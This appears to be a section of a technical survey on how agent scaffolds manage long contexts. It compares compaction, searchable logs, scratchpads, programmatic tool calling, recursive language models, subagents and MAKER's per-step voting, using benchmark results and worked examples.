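Suppose each step of the exam agent's run adds 5,000 tokens. At step 4, the agent opens a long email about a biology exam. It copies the date into the spreadsheet and ignores a room-booking reference, RB-70418. At step 104, it finds that the room is too small, and the booking system requires the reference for any change. By then the run has produced about 520,000 tokens.

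| Method | What is left of the email at step 104 | How the agent can get the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in a million-token window, with or without old reasoning | The full text | Find it in the context |
| Clearing tool results at 100,000 tokens | The record of having opened it | Open the email again |
| Compaction at 150,000 tokens | Probably only the date, after three summaries | Search the inbox again |
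| Context reset | Whatever the handoff mentions | Search the inbox again |
| Memory files, after the email has left the context | Whatever the agent noted at step 4, probably the date | Check the notes, then search the inbox |
| Compaction with a searchable log | The full text, outside the context | Search the log for "RB-" or "booking" |

A summarizer that usually kept such references might still lose this one. If each summary had an 80% chance of including it, the reference would remain after three summaries about half the time.

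Most of these methods work here because the email is still in the inbox. If the reference had appeared only once, in the response to the agent's own booking request, repeating the call might book a second room. Then only the full history and the log would be certain to contain the reference.

The example shows that the central weakness of shortening a history is having to choose what to discard before it is clear what later steps will require. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with memory, where Claude must decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next". Keeping the date and ignoring the reference was a sensible choice at step 4. A better model might guess better, but it can't be certain which details a later step will require.

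A log puts off the choice until the agent searches, which makes sense because stored text takes up little space. It doesn't remove the problem entirely. The booking system prompted for the reference by name, so the agent knew what to look for. If the same email had also included the fact that the room has no power outlets, an agent planning a computer-based exam would need that fact just as much, but nothing would prompt it to search.

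### CliffCompaction: dropping text without rewriting it

A summary that is mostly right may be more dangerous than an obvious gap. That is the view of Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, who argue that a model with a good summary assumes it has everything and doesn't go back to the original files. Their method for coding agents shortens the history by fixed rules, without asking a model to summarize it:

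- It keeps the system prompt, the task description and the most recent turns in full.
- It keeps older tool results of up to 500 characters word for word and drops longer ones.
- It cuts each tool call to a short signature, such as the tool's name and a file path.
- It cuts each of the agent's older thoughts to 300 characters.

CliffCompaction also never compacts text it has already compacted. The context consists of *Cₜ₋₁*, the shortened block from the last compaction, followed by *Lₜ*, the text added since then. When the context reaches the threshold, the scaffold makes a new block *Cₜ* from *Lₜ* alone and discards *Cₜ₋₁*. In the exam example, the email would disappear at the first compaction and the record of opening it at the second. After that, old information survives only if the agent has repeated it in its later work.

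On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out from a command line, the method halved the cost of running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6:

| Context handling | Compaction threshold (tokens) | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | None | 59.2% | $0.40 |
| Summaries | 16,000 | 55.5% | $0.26 |
| CliffCompaction | 16,000 | 61.4% | $0.19 |
| Summaries | 8,000 | 43.0% | $0.60 |
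| CliffCompaction | 8,000 | 50.0% | $0.25 |

The gain over full context is smaller than the variation between runs, so we can safely conclude only that the agent did about as well at half the cost. GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, also did at least as well at half the cost. The advantage over summaries is clearer, and it held in a test with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In that test, GLM 5.3 Flash solved 76.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with CliffCompaction and 71.0% with Claude Code's own compaction, at a similar context size.

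The "up to 50%" saving is a best case. On the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, where runs are shorter, a threshold of 16,000 tokens cut Kimi K2.6's cost only from $0.19 to $0.17, and its success rate fell from 73.9% to 71.9%. With the newer Kimi K2.7, a sliding window, which drops the oldest turns, solved slightly more bugs than CliffCompaction. The sliding window also cost more than keeping the full context, because it changes the start of the prompt so often.

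The longest runs came from KernelBench, where agents try to speed up programs for graphics processors and a single run can exceed a million tokens. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256,000-token window before step 200, and the agent's code ended up 1.30 times as fast as the starting point on average. With CliffCompaction, the speedup was 2.23 times after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400. But ordinary summaries reached 3.47 times after 400 steps and cost $8.10 per problem, compared with $8.32 for CliffCompaction. On these runs, most of the benefit seems to come from being able to continue, and little from not rewriting the history.

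Coding is also a relatively easy test for a method that discards so much of the history, because the agent's earlier work is still in the files it edited and it can reread them at any time. In a negotiation by email, the agent could recover less of what was discarded. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their method with memory stores or with models trained to manage their own context.

### GrepMem: keeping everything and searching it

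Yang and colleagues tested GrepMem on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, with a window of only 32,768 tokens. They trained a separate copy of the model for each way of handling context, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers on practice tasks.

In their main test, ContextBench, an agent reads a stream of records of up to 968,000 tokens and only then gets 24 questions. In one part, the agent has to give exact values, and in the other, it has to find or count entries in service logs. They also tested agents on three BrowseComp-Plus research questions at a time and on questions about recordings of other agents' runs. The table shows percent accuracy after training.

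| Method | Exact values | Log entries and counts | Research questions | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 26.6 |
| Clearing old tool results | 20.7 | 6.6 | 34.8 | 44.9 |
| Summaries | 13.9 | 6.6 | 38.1 | 45.2 |
| MemGPT-style memory | 99.9 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 45.4 |
| GrepMem | 97.4 | 95.3 | 46.9 | 46.1 |

GrepMem's main result is a score of 95% to 97% on ContextBench, compared with at most 21% for methods that discard information. The test's design makes that gap almost inevitable. The longest streams contain 16,000 records, the values end in arbitrary, unguessable codes, and the model can write at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so no summary of that length could hold all the codes.

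MemGPT-style memory is the more interesting comparison because it also keeps every message. It matched GrepMem on exact values but scored only 50% on the logs. A likely reason is that its search tool counts the messages that contain a word, and one message may hold many log entries, whereas GrepMem's tool counts matching lines. Counting entries is a linear task, the kind that is hard for long-context models, but here ordinary software does it in one call.

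GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summaries on the research questions is less reliable than it looks. Before training, summaries were ahead, 45.2% to 40.9%. Training improved GrepMem but made the summarizing agent worse. The summarizing agent still scored 42.9% at the second-to-last checkpoint, so part of the lead may come from a chance drop at the final one.

On the recorded runs, the four methods that can continue past the window scored within 1.2 points of each other. GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries for almost no gain. The agents in this test didn't know the questions in advance either, but many questions were about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. Not knowing what later steps will need therefore does little harm unless one of them needs an exact detail.

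Most of GrepMem's success on ContextBench came from the scaffold. Before any training, the model scored 93.9% on exact values and 75.0% on the logs. Training helped mainly with the logs, where the agent has to write good patterns and combine the results.

These figures come from one small model with a small window. Pattern searches also miss synonyms, so an agent that searches for "room" won't find an email that says "venue". A complete log also keeps any sensitive information that passes through the agent, so the log's owner has to control who can read it and how long it is kept.

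### A scratchpad that helped none of ten models

*Beyond pass@1* has the strongest evidence against giving agents a memory. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and ran each one three times. They scored each run by the share of subtasks the agent completed, weighted by importance.

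Half the runs used the plain ReAct loop. The other half added a scratchpad where the agent could save notes with a tool call. The scaffold inserted all the notes so far into the prompt at every turn. The table gives average scores on tasks that would take a person more than half an hour.

| Model | Plain loop | With scratchpad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
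| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

No model improved. Khanal and colleagues count six models as hurt and four as unaffected, but of the three models that lost 0.03, they count two as hurt and one, DeepSeek V3, as unaffected. They give no error margins for the differences, so the clearest evidence of harm comes from the four models that lost 0.06 or more. On tasks of up to half an hour, the two Llama models had gained slightly from the scratchpad.

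*Beyond pass@1* attributes this to overhead, because saving a note uses up a step and a growing scratchpad takes up space in every prompt. This is plausible, but Khanal and colleagues did not test it. They could have done so, for example, by letting the agent save notes without using up a step or by showing notes only on request.

GrepMem avoids most of that overhead. Its scaffold records everything automatically, so the agent uses no steps for writing. The log stays outside the prompt, and a search adds only the matching lines. Yang and colleagues also exempted up to ten replies per run from the turn limit when those replies only searched the log.

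More importantly, the scratchpad had almost nothing to recover. Runs lasted at most 70 steps, and the scaffold cut every tool result to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. At one result per step, that makes at most about 70,000 tokens of tool output. The plain loop removed none of it, so a note could only repeat something already in the context. In the ContextBench runs, by contrast, the agent processed up to 30 times as much text as the window could hold, and the plain loop scored zero.

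The two results are compatible, and they agree where the conditions are similar. On recorded runs short enough to fit in the context window, GrepMem scored 48.3% and summaries 48.2%. A memory store is worth its overhead when a run outgrows the window and a later step needs an exact detail. The advice in *Beyond pass@1* against memory on long tasks is too broad, because its tasks take a person a long time but often take an agent only a few steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls.

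A model's skill with the tools may also matter. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B responded to about a third of its compactions under the MemGPT-style memory with a memory command instead of the required summary. But the scratchpad hurt Kimi K2.5 the most, even though it was one of the strongest models that Khanal and colleagues tested, so weak models can't be the whole explanation.

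## Letting the model read long inputs through code

Clearing, compaction and searchable logs deal with text that has already entered the model's context. A scaffold can also keep most of a long input out of the context from the start, by letting the model write programs that go through the input and return only what the model needs.

### Programmatic tool calling

Suppose a shopping assistant needs the three cheapest kettles in stock, and the shop's catalogue tool always returns all 200 products, at about 150 tokens each. An ordinary tool call would add 30,000 tokens to the context. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tool:

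```python
products = json.loads(await get_catalogue({}))
kettles = [p for p in products if p["type"] == "kettle" and p["stock"] > 0]
kettles.sort(key=lambda p: p["price"])
for p in kettles[:3]:
    print(p["name"], p["price"])
```

The program receives all 200 records, selects the kettles that are in stock, sorts them by price and prints three rows. Only these rows, perhaps 50 tokens, enter the model's context.

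Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents a version in which the program runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. When the program reaches a tool call, it pauses until the developer's software returns the result. The result goes to the program, not the model, so the program can make dozens of calls in a loop without the model having to run between them.

Navid (2025), in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, had Claude identify which of eight engineers had overspent their travel budgets. Each engineer had a long list of expenses with receipt links and approval records. With ordinary tool calls, the input grew from about 2,500 tokens to nearly 52,000 once the expenses arrived, and the model had to add them up itself. With programmatic calls, the input never exceeded 6,000 tokens. Total token use fell from 110,473 to 15,919, but the time taken barely changed (34.9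 seconds instead of 35.4). The demonstration suits the method well because the records are bulky and the question needs only a sum for each person.

The savings are smaller on more varied work. In an internal test of a project-management agent with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens and the same accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, scores didn't change and costs rose by about 8%. Agents there make one or two calls per turn and must interpret each result before making the next call, so a program has nothing to combine or filter.

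Like a log search, a filter can miss synonyms. If the shop lists one kettle as a "water boiler", a filter for "kettle" will leave it out, and nothing in the context will show that it exists. By contrast, an agent that clears old tool results has had a chance to read them. The full catalogue is still available, though, so an agent that suspects a gap can run a broader search.

### Filtering search results before the model reads them

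This method suits web search because much of a page's HTML is irrelevant to the question. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compares two Claude models with and without the ability to filter search results and web pages in code, using the benchmarks BrowseComp and DeepsearchQA. Each BrowseComp question requires a single fact that is hard to find online. DeepsearchQA questions have many answers, and the F1 score falls when a model misses some or adds wrong ones.

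| Model and test | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| Opus 4.6, DeepsearchQA | 69.8% | 77.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, DeepsearchQA | 52.6% | 59.4% |

The base models stayed the same, so the gains come from the scaffold. The gains averaged 11 points, with 24% fewer input tokens. But token use weighted by price fell for Sonnet 4.6 and rose for Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the cost depends on how much code the model writes.

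The agents' only tools were search and page fetching, so the baseline was low. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 reached 84% on BrowseComp in a different setup with compaction. Some of the 16-point gain might therefore disappear in a scaffold that already manages context in other ways.

A developer could also build fixed filters into each tool, but would then have to foresee what every task needs. Anthropic argues that the model should decide what to filter, and gives the example of a large table from which the agent needs only one column. The scaffold still has to provide the sandbox and connect the tools to it, but it becomes more general, and the result depends more on how well the model writes code.

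### The input as a variable

Programmatic tool calling keeps tool results out of the context, but the user's own input still goes into it. Ordinary code is also limited in what it can judge. It can sort products by price, but it can't reliably tell whether an email is a complaint. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, address both limits. A recursive language model, or RLM, is a scaffold that stores the whole input outside the context and lets the model's code call other models on parts of it. It works as follows:

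1. The scaffold starts a programming session that remembers its variables, and stores the input in one of them. It also adds a function that sends text to a model and returns the reply.
2. The root model, which is in charge of the task, sees only a description of the input, such as its length, its first few characters and how to access the rest.
3. The root model writes code, and the scaffold runs it.
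4. The scaffold adds the code to the root model's context, along with a shortened version of anything the code printed.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code stores an answer in a variable called `Final`, which the scaffold returns to the user.

For example, a root model that has to list every exam mentioned in 10,000 emails could write:

```python
found = []
for i in range(0, len(emails), 50):
    batch = "\n".join(emails[i:i+50])
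    found.append(llm_query("List every exam and its date:\n" + batch))
Final = "\n".join(found)
```

These five lines make 200 calls to a model, each with 50 emails. The root model reads none of the emails, and it doesn't have to write out the answer either, because the code assembles it from the replies.

The root model's context still grows with every turn, but slowly. If its window holds *K* tokens and each turn adds at most *c*, the model can take about *K*/*c* turns. With GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per turn, that is 136 turns. The code in each turn can make any number of sub-calls.

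Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a scaffold that looks similar but is much less capable. It also offers code execution, search and sub-calls, but it puts the prompt straight into the model's window, so a long prompt overflows or needs compaction. The model has to write the final answer itself, which limits the answer's length. Code can't trigger sub-calls, so the model has to write out each request. For the 10,000 emails, it would have to write 200 requests one by one, whereas the RLM can make them all in a single loop.

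### One run that worked and one that didn't

In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to answer a question using 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The question described a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who won its beauty pageant in the year of its thirteenth anniversary. GPT-5 first wrote a keyword search that included terms from the question, such as "beauty pageant", and "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew that the question didn't name. The search found a promising article, and a sub-call on it returned the winner's name. GPT-5 used two more sub-calls to check the name, then gave the right answer. The run cost about 8 cents because the models read very little of the text, but its success depended on GPT-5 guessing which stew the question meant.

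Searching for keywords doesn't work when every line matters. OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from OOLONG, gives a model a list of trivia questions, each with a user number. The model has to sort the questions into categories such as "location" or "abbreviation" and then list all pairs of users who meet some condition. In one run, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B sent nearly 800 questions to a sub-model in batches of 100. Its code then found the 131 users who met the condition and combined them into 8,515 pairs.

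This task is quadratic, but the models did only a linear amount of work, because they judged each question once and ordinary code did the pairing in a few milliseconds. The same division of labor suits plain OOLONG, which needs a model to sort items into categories but can leave the counting, which is hard for models, to code.

The run still failed. Qwen3-Coder had a complete answer in a variable after its first turn, but it kept checking the answer and generating it again with new sub-calls. When the scaffold finally prompted it for a result, the model wrote a wrong answer from its own context instead of returning the variable. The run cost $1.12.

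### Results with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the root model, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls, on four kinds of task. Each BrowseComp-Plus question came with 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. Questions about code came with collections of up to 4.2 million tokens. OOLONG inputs had 131,000 tokens and OOLONG-Pairs inputs had 32,000, so both fit in GPT-5's context window. Depth is the number of levels of sub-calls. At depth 0 there are none, at depth 1 the root model's code can call ordinary models, and from depth 2 it can call further RLMs.

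| Method | Questions about code | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code and sub-calls, input in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
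| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its window, so that comparison shows only that an RLM can handle inputs too long for the model's window. OpenCode, an ordinary open-source coding agent, did about as well as the depth-1 RLM when it had the documents in a file, answering four more of the 150 questions correctly. It also scored zero when the documents were placed in its window instead. Finding a few facts in a huge collection therefore depends on storing the collection outside the window and giving the model tools to search it, which a developer can do without an RLM.

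OOLONG is a better test of long-context degradation, since the input fits in the model's window. The depth-1 RLM scored 12 points more than GPT-5 alone and 10 more than compaction, but the test has only 50 questions, so 12 points is about six questions. The agent that had code and sub-calls but kept the input in its window did worse than GPT-5 alone and cost twice as much as the RLM. This suggests that sub-calls help little if the model can't easily pass parts of the input to them.

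The jump from 0.1 to 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs is the most impressive result, but it partly reflects the length of the answers. Writing out 8,515 pairs takes tens of thousands of tokens, while an RLM can return them in a variable. That may also be why OpenCode did badly on this test and well on the others. To save money, the compaction runs used a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, to write the summaries. In a check on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-5-nano did about as well as GPT-5, so the substitution probably didn't matter much there.

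An RLM can be cheaper than having a model read the whole input. Having GPT-5-mini read the BrowseComp-Plus documents would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, if its context window were large enough, while the RLM averaged $0.99. On OOLONG, where every line matters, the RLM was more expensive, at $0.43 per question compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of the base model, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer were very expensive. Zhang and colleagues also made all sub-calls one after another, which slowed the runs. Making them in parallel would be faster but would not reduce the cost.

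### How much the sub-calls matter

At depth 0, the model can search, cut and count the input with code, but it can't ask another model about any part of it. Comparing depth 0 with depth 1 therefore separates the effect of storing the input in a variable from the effect of sub-calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 88.0 without sub-calls, so nearly all the improvement came from the variable and the code. On OOLONG, it scored 36.0 without sub-calls, less than it scored by reading the text directly. Without sub-calls, it had to guess each category from keywords. Adding them raised the score by 20 points.

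That second finding has not held up well. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reran the RLM at Apple with the same models. The table compares its GPT-5 scores with the originals.

| Task | No sub-calls, original | No sub-calls, rerun | Sub-calls, original | Sub-calls, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 58.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
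| BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| OOLONG | 36.0 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

In the rerun, sub-calls added only 2.5 points on OOLONG and lowered the other two scores. The two groups' OOLONG scores without sub-calls differ by 14.5 points, which is more than the RLM's original lead over GPT-5 alone. Differences this large are perhaps unsurprising with 50 questions and a method whose path depends on the first program the model happens to write. Both groups found that the RLM with sub-calls beat GPT-5 alone on OOLONG, by 12 points in the original and 9 in the rerun.

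Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion isn't the main source of an RLM's success. That seems right for GPT-5 on these three tasks. But they didn't rerun OOLONG-Pairs, where sub-calls helped most. And with Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls slightly improved all three scores.

They also propose an alternative, SRLM, which spends the extra computation on repeated attempts. It runs eight programs in parallel and keeps those that arrive at the most common answer. It then picks one of these based on the model's stated confidence at each step and the length of its output, since long reasoning often indicates uncertainty. Without any sub-calls, SRLM scored 60.7 on OOLONG and 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5. It takes about as long as a single RLM run, but some of its advantage comes from making eight attempts instead of one.

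The two groups also disagree about shorter inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that the RLM beat GPT-5 in their tests at every length above about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues found that it often did worse than the base model below 131,000 tokens. Their tests covered a wider range of material, including long dialogues and documents, where an answer may depend on the whole text. RLMs helped less on these than on code and structured data. A program can split a list of trivia questions between any two lines without losing anything, but if it splits a conversation, it may separate a remark from much earlier text needed to understand it.

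Adding more levels of sub-calls is even riskier. GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3, although that test has only 20 questions. But Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 to 32.0. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors in its code than GPT-5, and every level of sub-calls that write their own code adds chances for an error. It also sometimes made thousands of sub-calls for a simple task where GPT-5 made about ten, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning against this to its instructions.

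### A reproduction in which a strong model got worse

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested RLMs with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In the simple retrieval test, a needle test, the model had to find a number hidden in a longer text.

| Test and model | Model alone | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
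| Simple retrieval, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Both models found the number every time on their own but sometimes missed it as RLMs. In one run, DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" in the text but instead answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training. Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell by more than 26 points when it had to work through code.

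Each score comes from one run on 20 items, so Kimi's drop on simple retrieval amounts to two items, and its drop on OOLONG to about five. The OOLONG inputs were also only 1,000 to 65,000 tokens long, compared with 131,000 in the original test. They fit easily in the models' windows, and Alizadeh and colleagues also often saw RLMs underperform at such lengths. The reproduction is decent evidence against using an RLM on short inputs, but it provides little evidence about the long inputs RLMs were designed for.

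DeepSeek's improvement on OOLONG is just as doubtful. Wang examined an early run that scored zero and found that DeepSeek had the right answers but had explained them at length instead of using the required format. So at least part of the rise from 0.0 to 42.1 reflects a change in how the model presented its answers. The RLMs also lost points over format. In one case, Kimi K2 computed an answer but returned the line of code that would print it instead of the answer itself. A scaffold that handled final answers more carefully could have avoided such losses, so some of the decline may come from this particular software rather than the general idea.

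The delays are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the number on its own, 89.3 seconds as a depth-1 RLM and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. *LCM* (2026), which proposes a rival method for managing context, calls this a "short-context penalty", because most requests fit in the window and gain nothing from the extra steps. A developer could avoid most of the penalty by sending short inputs straight to the model and using an RLM only above a certain length. The RLM's instructions may add to the delay, since they strongly encourage the root model to use sub-calls as much as possible, whether or not the task needs them.

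### Training a model to work through code

The models in these tests had not learned to act as RLMs, and many of their mistakes came from misusing the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B to act as one. They recorded 2,250 runs of the much larger Qwen3-Coder on 750 tasks unrelated to the tests, and removed those that scored zero or ended after a single turn. They also corrected common mistakes, such as returning the name of a variable instead of its contents. They then trained the small model to imitate the roughly 1,000 remaining runs, which took 48 hours of computing on an H100 processor.

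They kept the training task small by training only the root model's part. The model could already handle sub-calls, which are ordinary requests about short texts, so it just had to learn how to inspect an input, divide it up and return a result.

In the same scaffold, the trained model scored a median of 28.3% higher than the untrained one across the four tasks and finished more than three times as fast. That gain is relative, and the starting scores were low. According to Wang, the untrained model scored 24 points on OOLONG in the original research, so a 28% gain would be about 7 points. Still, this is a large effect for so little training. It is hard to count as evidence for either scaffolds or better models, because the training made the model better at using one particular scaffold.

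In a second experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find particular passages among similar ones. The training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two planted passages, but the model's scores also improved on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight. An RLM should transfer this way more readily than a model that reads directly, because a loop that works on 50 pages also works on 1,000, and the root model's context looks much the same in both cases.

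### Later models and variants

The newest model that Zhang and colleagues ran as an RLM is GPT-5.2. They tested it on LongCoT-mini, where the prompts are short but the problems require long chains of dependent steps. The overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6, but only because chess rose from 36.6 to 93.0, while mathematics fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and computer science from 40.4 to 11.0.

Detailed hints on how to split up the problems raised the RLM's overall score to 65.6 and brought its mathematics score back to 32.0. The hints tell the root model to plan the steps, leave all the solving to sub-calls and check each answer before using it. Without the scaffold, similar hints lowered GPT-5.2's score to 28.6, so they work only with the RLM. But people wrote the hints with these problems in mind, which makes the result less relevant to an agent that has to handle tasks that aren't known in advance.

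*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) combines the RLM with something like a context reset, in which a new root model starts from the saved results of the previous one. GPT-5-mini scored 38% on OOLONG's show transcripts with this method and 14% without it, while the cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.44. On RULER, a collection of mostly simpler retrieval tests, its score rose only from 87% to 92%. As with GPT-5, the gains were larger where the answer depends on more of the text.

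Stronger models could change the comparison in either direction. They should make fewer coding errors and waste fewer sub-calls, but they may also need less help with texts that fit in their windows. An OOLONG input of 131,000 tokens fills only an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's window, so the RLM's advantage on such inputs could shrink or disappear. The BrowseComp-Plus collections are at least six times the size of that window, so even a stronger model needs a scaffold to choose what it reads.

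## Splitting a long task among steps and subagents

A recursive language model divides a stored input and sends the pieces to other models. A scaffold can also divide the work, so that no single agent has to keep the whole history in its context.

### A fresh window for each part

In the most common arrangement, a lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the job and hands out parts of it to subagents. Each subagent starts with an empty context window and a written brief, and returns a result. Claude Code works this way, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains. If the main agent needs to find out how a large program handles logins, it can have a subagent read dozens of files and send back a summary, so the files themselves never enter the main agent's context.

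Suppose *g* subagents read equal shares of *N* tokens of material and return *r* tokens each. Each subagent then reads *N*/*g* tokens, and the orchestrator reads *g* × *r*. Adding subagents shortens their contexts but lengthens the orchestrator's, so the longest context is as short as possible when the two are equal, at *g* = √(*N*/*r*). For 128,000 tokens of course data and 500-token results, that means 16 subagents, and every agent reads 8,000 tokens plus its instructions and tool descriptions.

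A subagent's result resembles a compaction summary, but the subagent receives the orchestrator's request before it starts reading, so it can better choose what to keep. Blockchain News's account of Anthropic's advice gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs a few facts from an order history of more than 2,000 tokens. A subagent can return only the 50 to 100 relevant tokens.

### Handoffs and joins

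Suppose an orchestrator splits the exam spreadsheet by course. It has read that project courses have no exam but leaves this out of the subagents' instructions, so one subagent copies last year's exam date for a project course. Another subagent, which can use Canvas but not the inbox, finds no announcement and reports that its course has no exam. The orchestrator can't distinguish this report from a correct one unless the subagent also lists where it looked.

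Two subagents can follow their briefs and still produce results that don't fit together. If one lists April 3 as 03/04 and the other as 04/03, each list makes sense by itself, but the combined spreadsheet will be out of order.

Other errors arise because no subagent sees both halves of a problem. If 16 subagents divide 1,000 exams evenly, about 94% of all pairs of exams are split between two subagents. Searching for overlapping exams within each share would therefore miss nearly all the overlaps. The orchestrator would have to compare the subagents' results itself or with code, and those results would have to include the information needed to compare them.

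Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a similar problem in code review. One subagent finds a flaw in how a program checks users' identities, and the flaw affects another subagent's analysis of the program's architecture. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on, and details often disappear after several such handoffs. Agents that edit the same files in parallel can also make incompatible changes. Anthropic therefore advises keeping small tasks, edits to one file and chains of dependent steps in a single context.

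### A million steps without an error

Some chains of dependent steps can nevertheless be divided down to one step per call. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a stopover. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution by themselves did well with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

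The researchers' system, MAKER, makes separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with the move and the new position, which goes into the next prompt. The context is therefore as short at the millionth move as at the first. In trials, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

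Short contexts were not enough, though. A model that gets 99% of moves right would make about 10,000 mistakes in a run of this length. MAKER therefore requests each move several times, counts identical replies as votes, and accepts the first answer to lead every other by *k* votes.

To see how well this works, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping its right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))*ᵏ* times as likely as the swapped one. These are also the odds that the right answer wins. For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, they are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. For a run of *s* steps that all have to be right, this gives

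success = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)⁻*ˢ*

The table shows the formula's results for 1,048,575 moves. A lead of one vote means accepting the first reply, which is the same as not voting.

| Lead required (*k*) | Expected wrong moves at *p* = 0.99 | Success at *p* = 0.99 | Success at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | Effectively 0% | Effectively 0% |
| 2 | 107 | Effectively 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% | 99.9% |
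| 4 | 0.01 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

At *p* = 0.99, raising *k* by one allows a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The number of votes stays modest, since a lead of four takes an average of about 4.1 votes per move, or 4.3 million for the whole task.

Voting works best on very short steps because the replies have to match exactly, and two replies that each covered many moves would rarely do so. Under the researchers' cost formula, with *p* = 0.99 and a 95% success target, asking for 100 moves per call would double the expected cost, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

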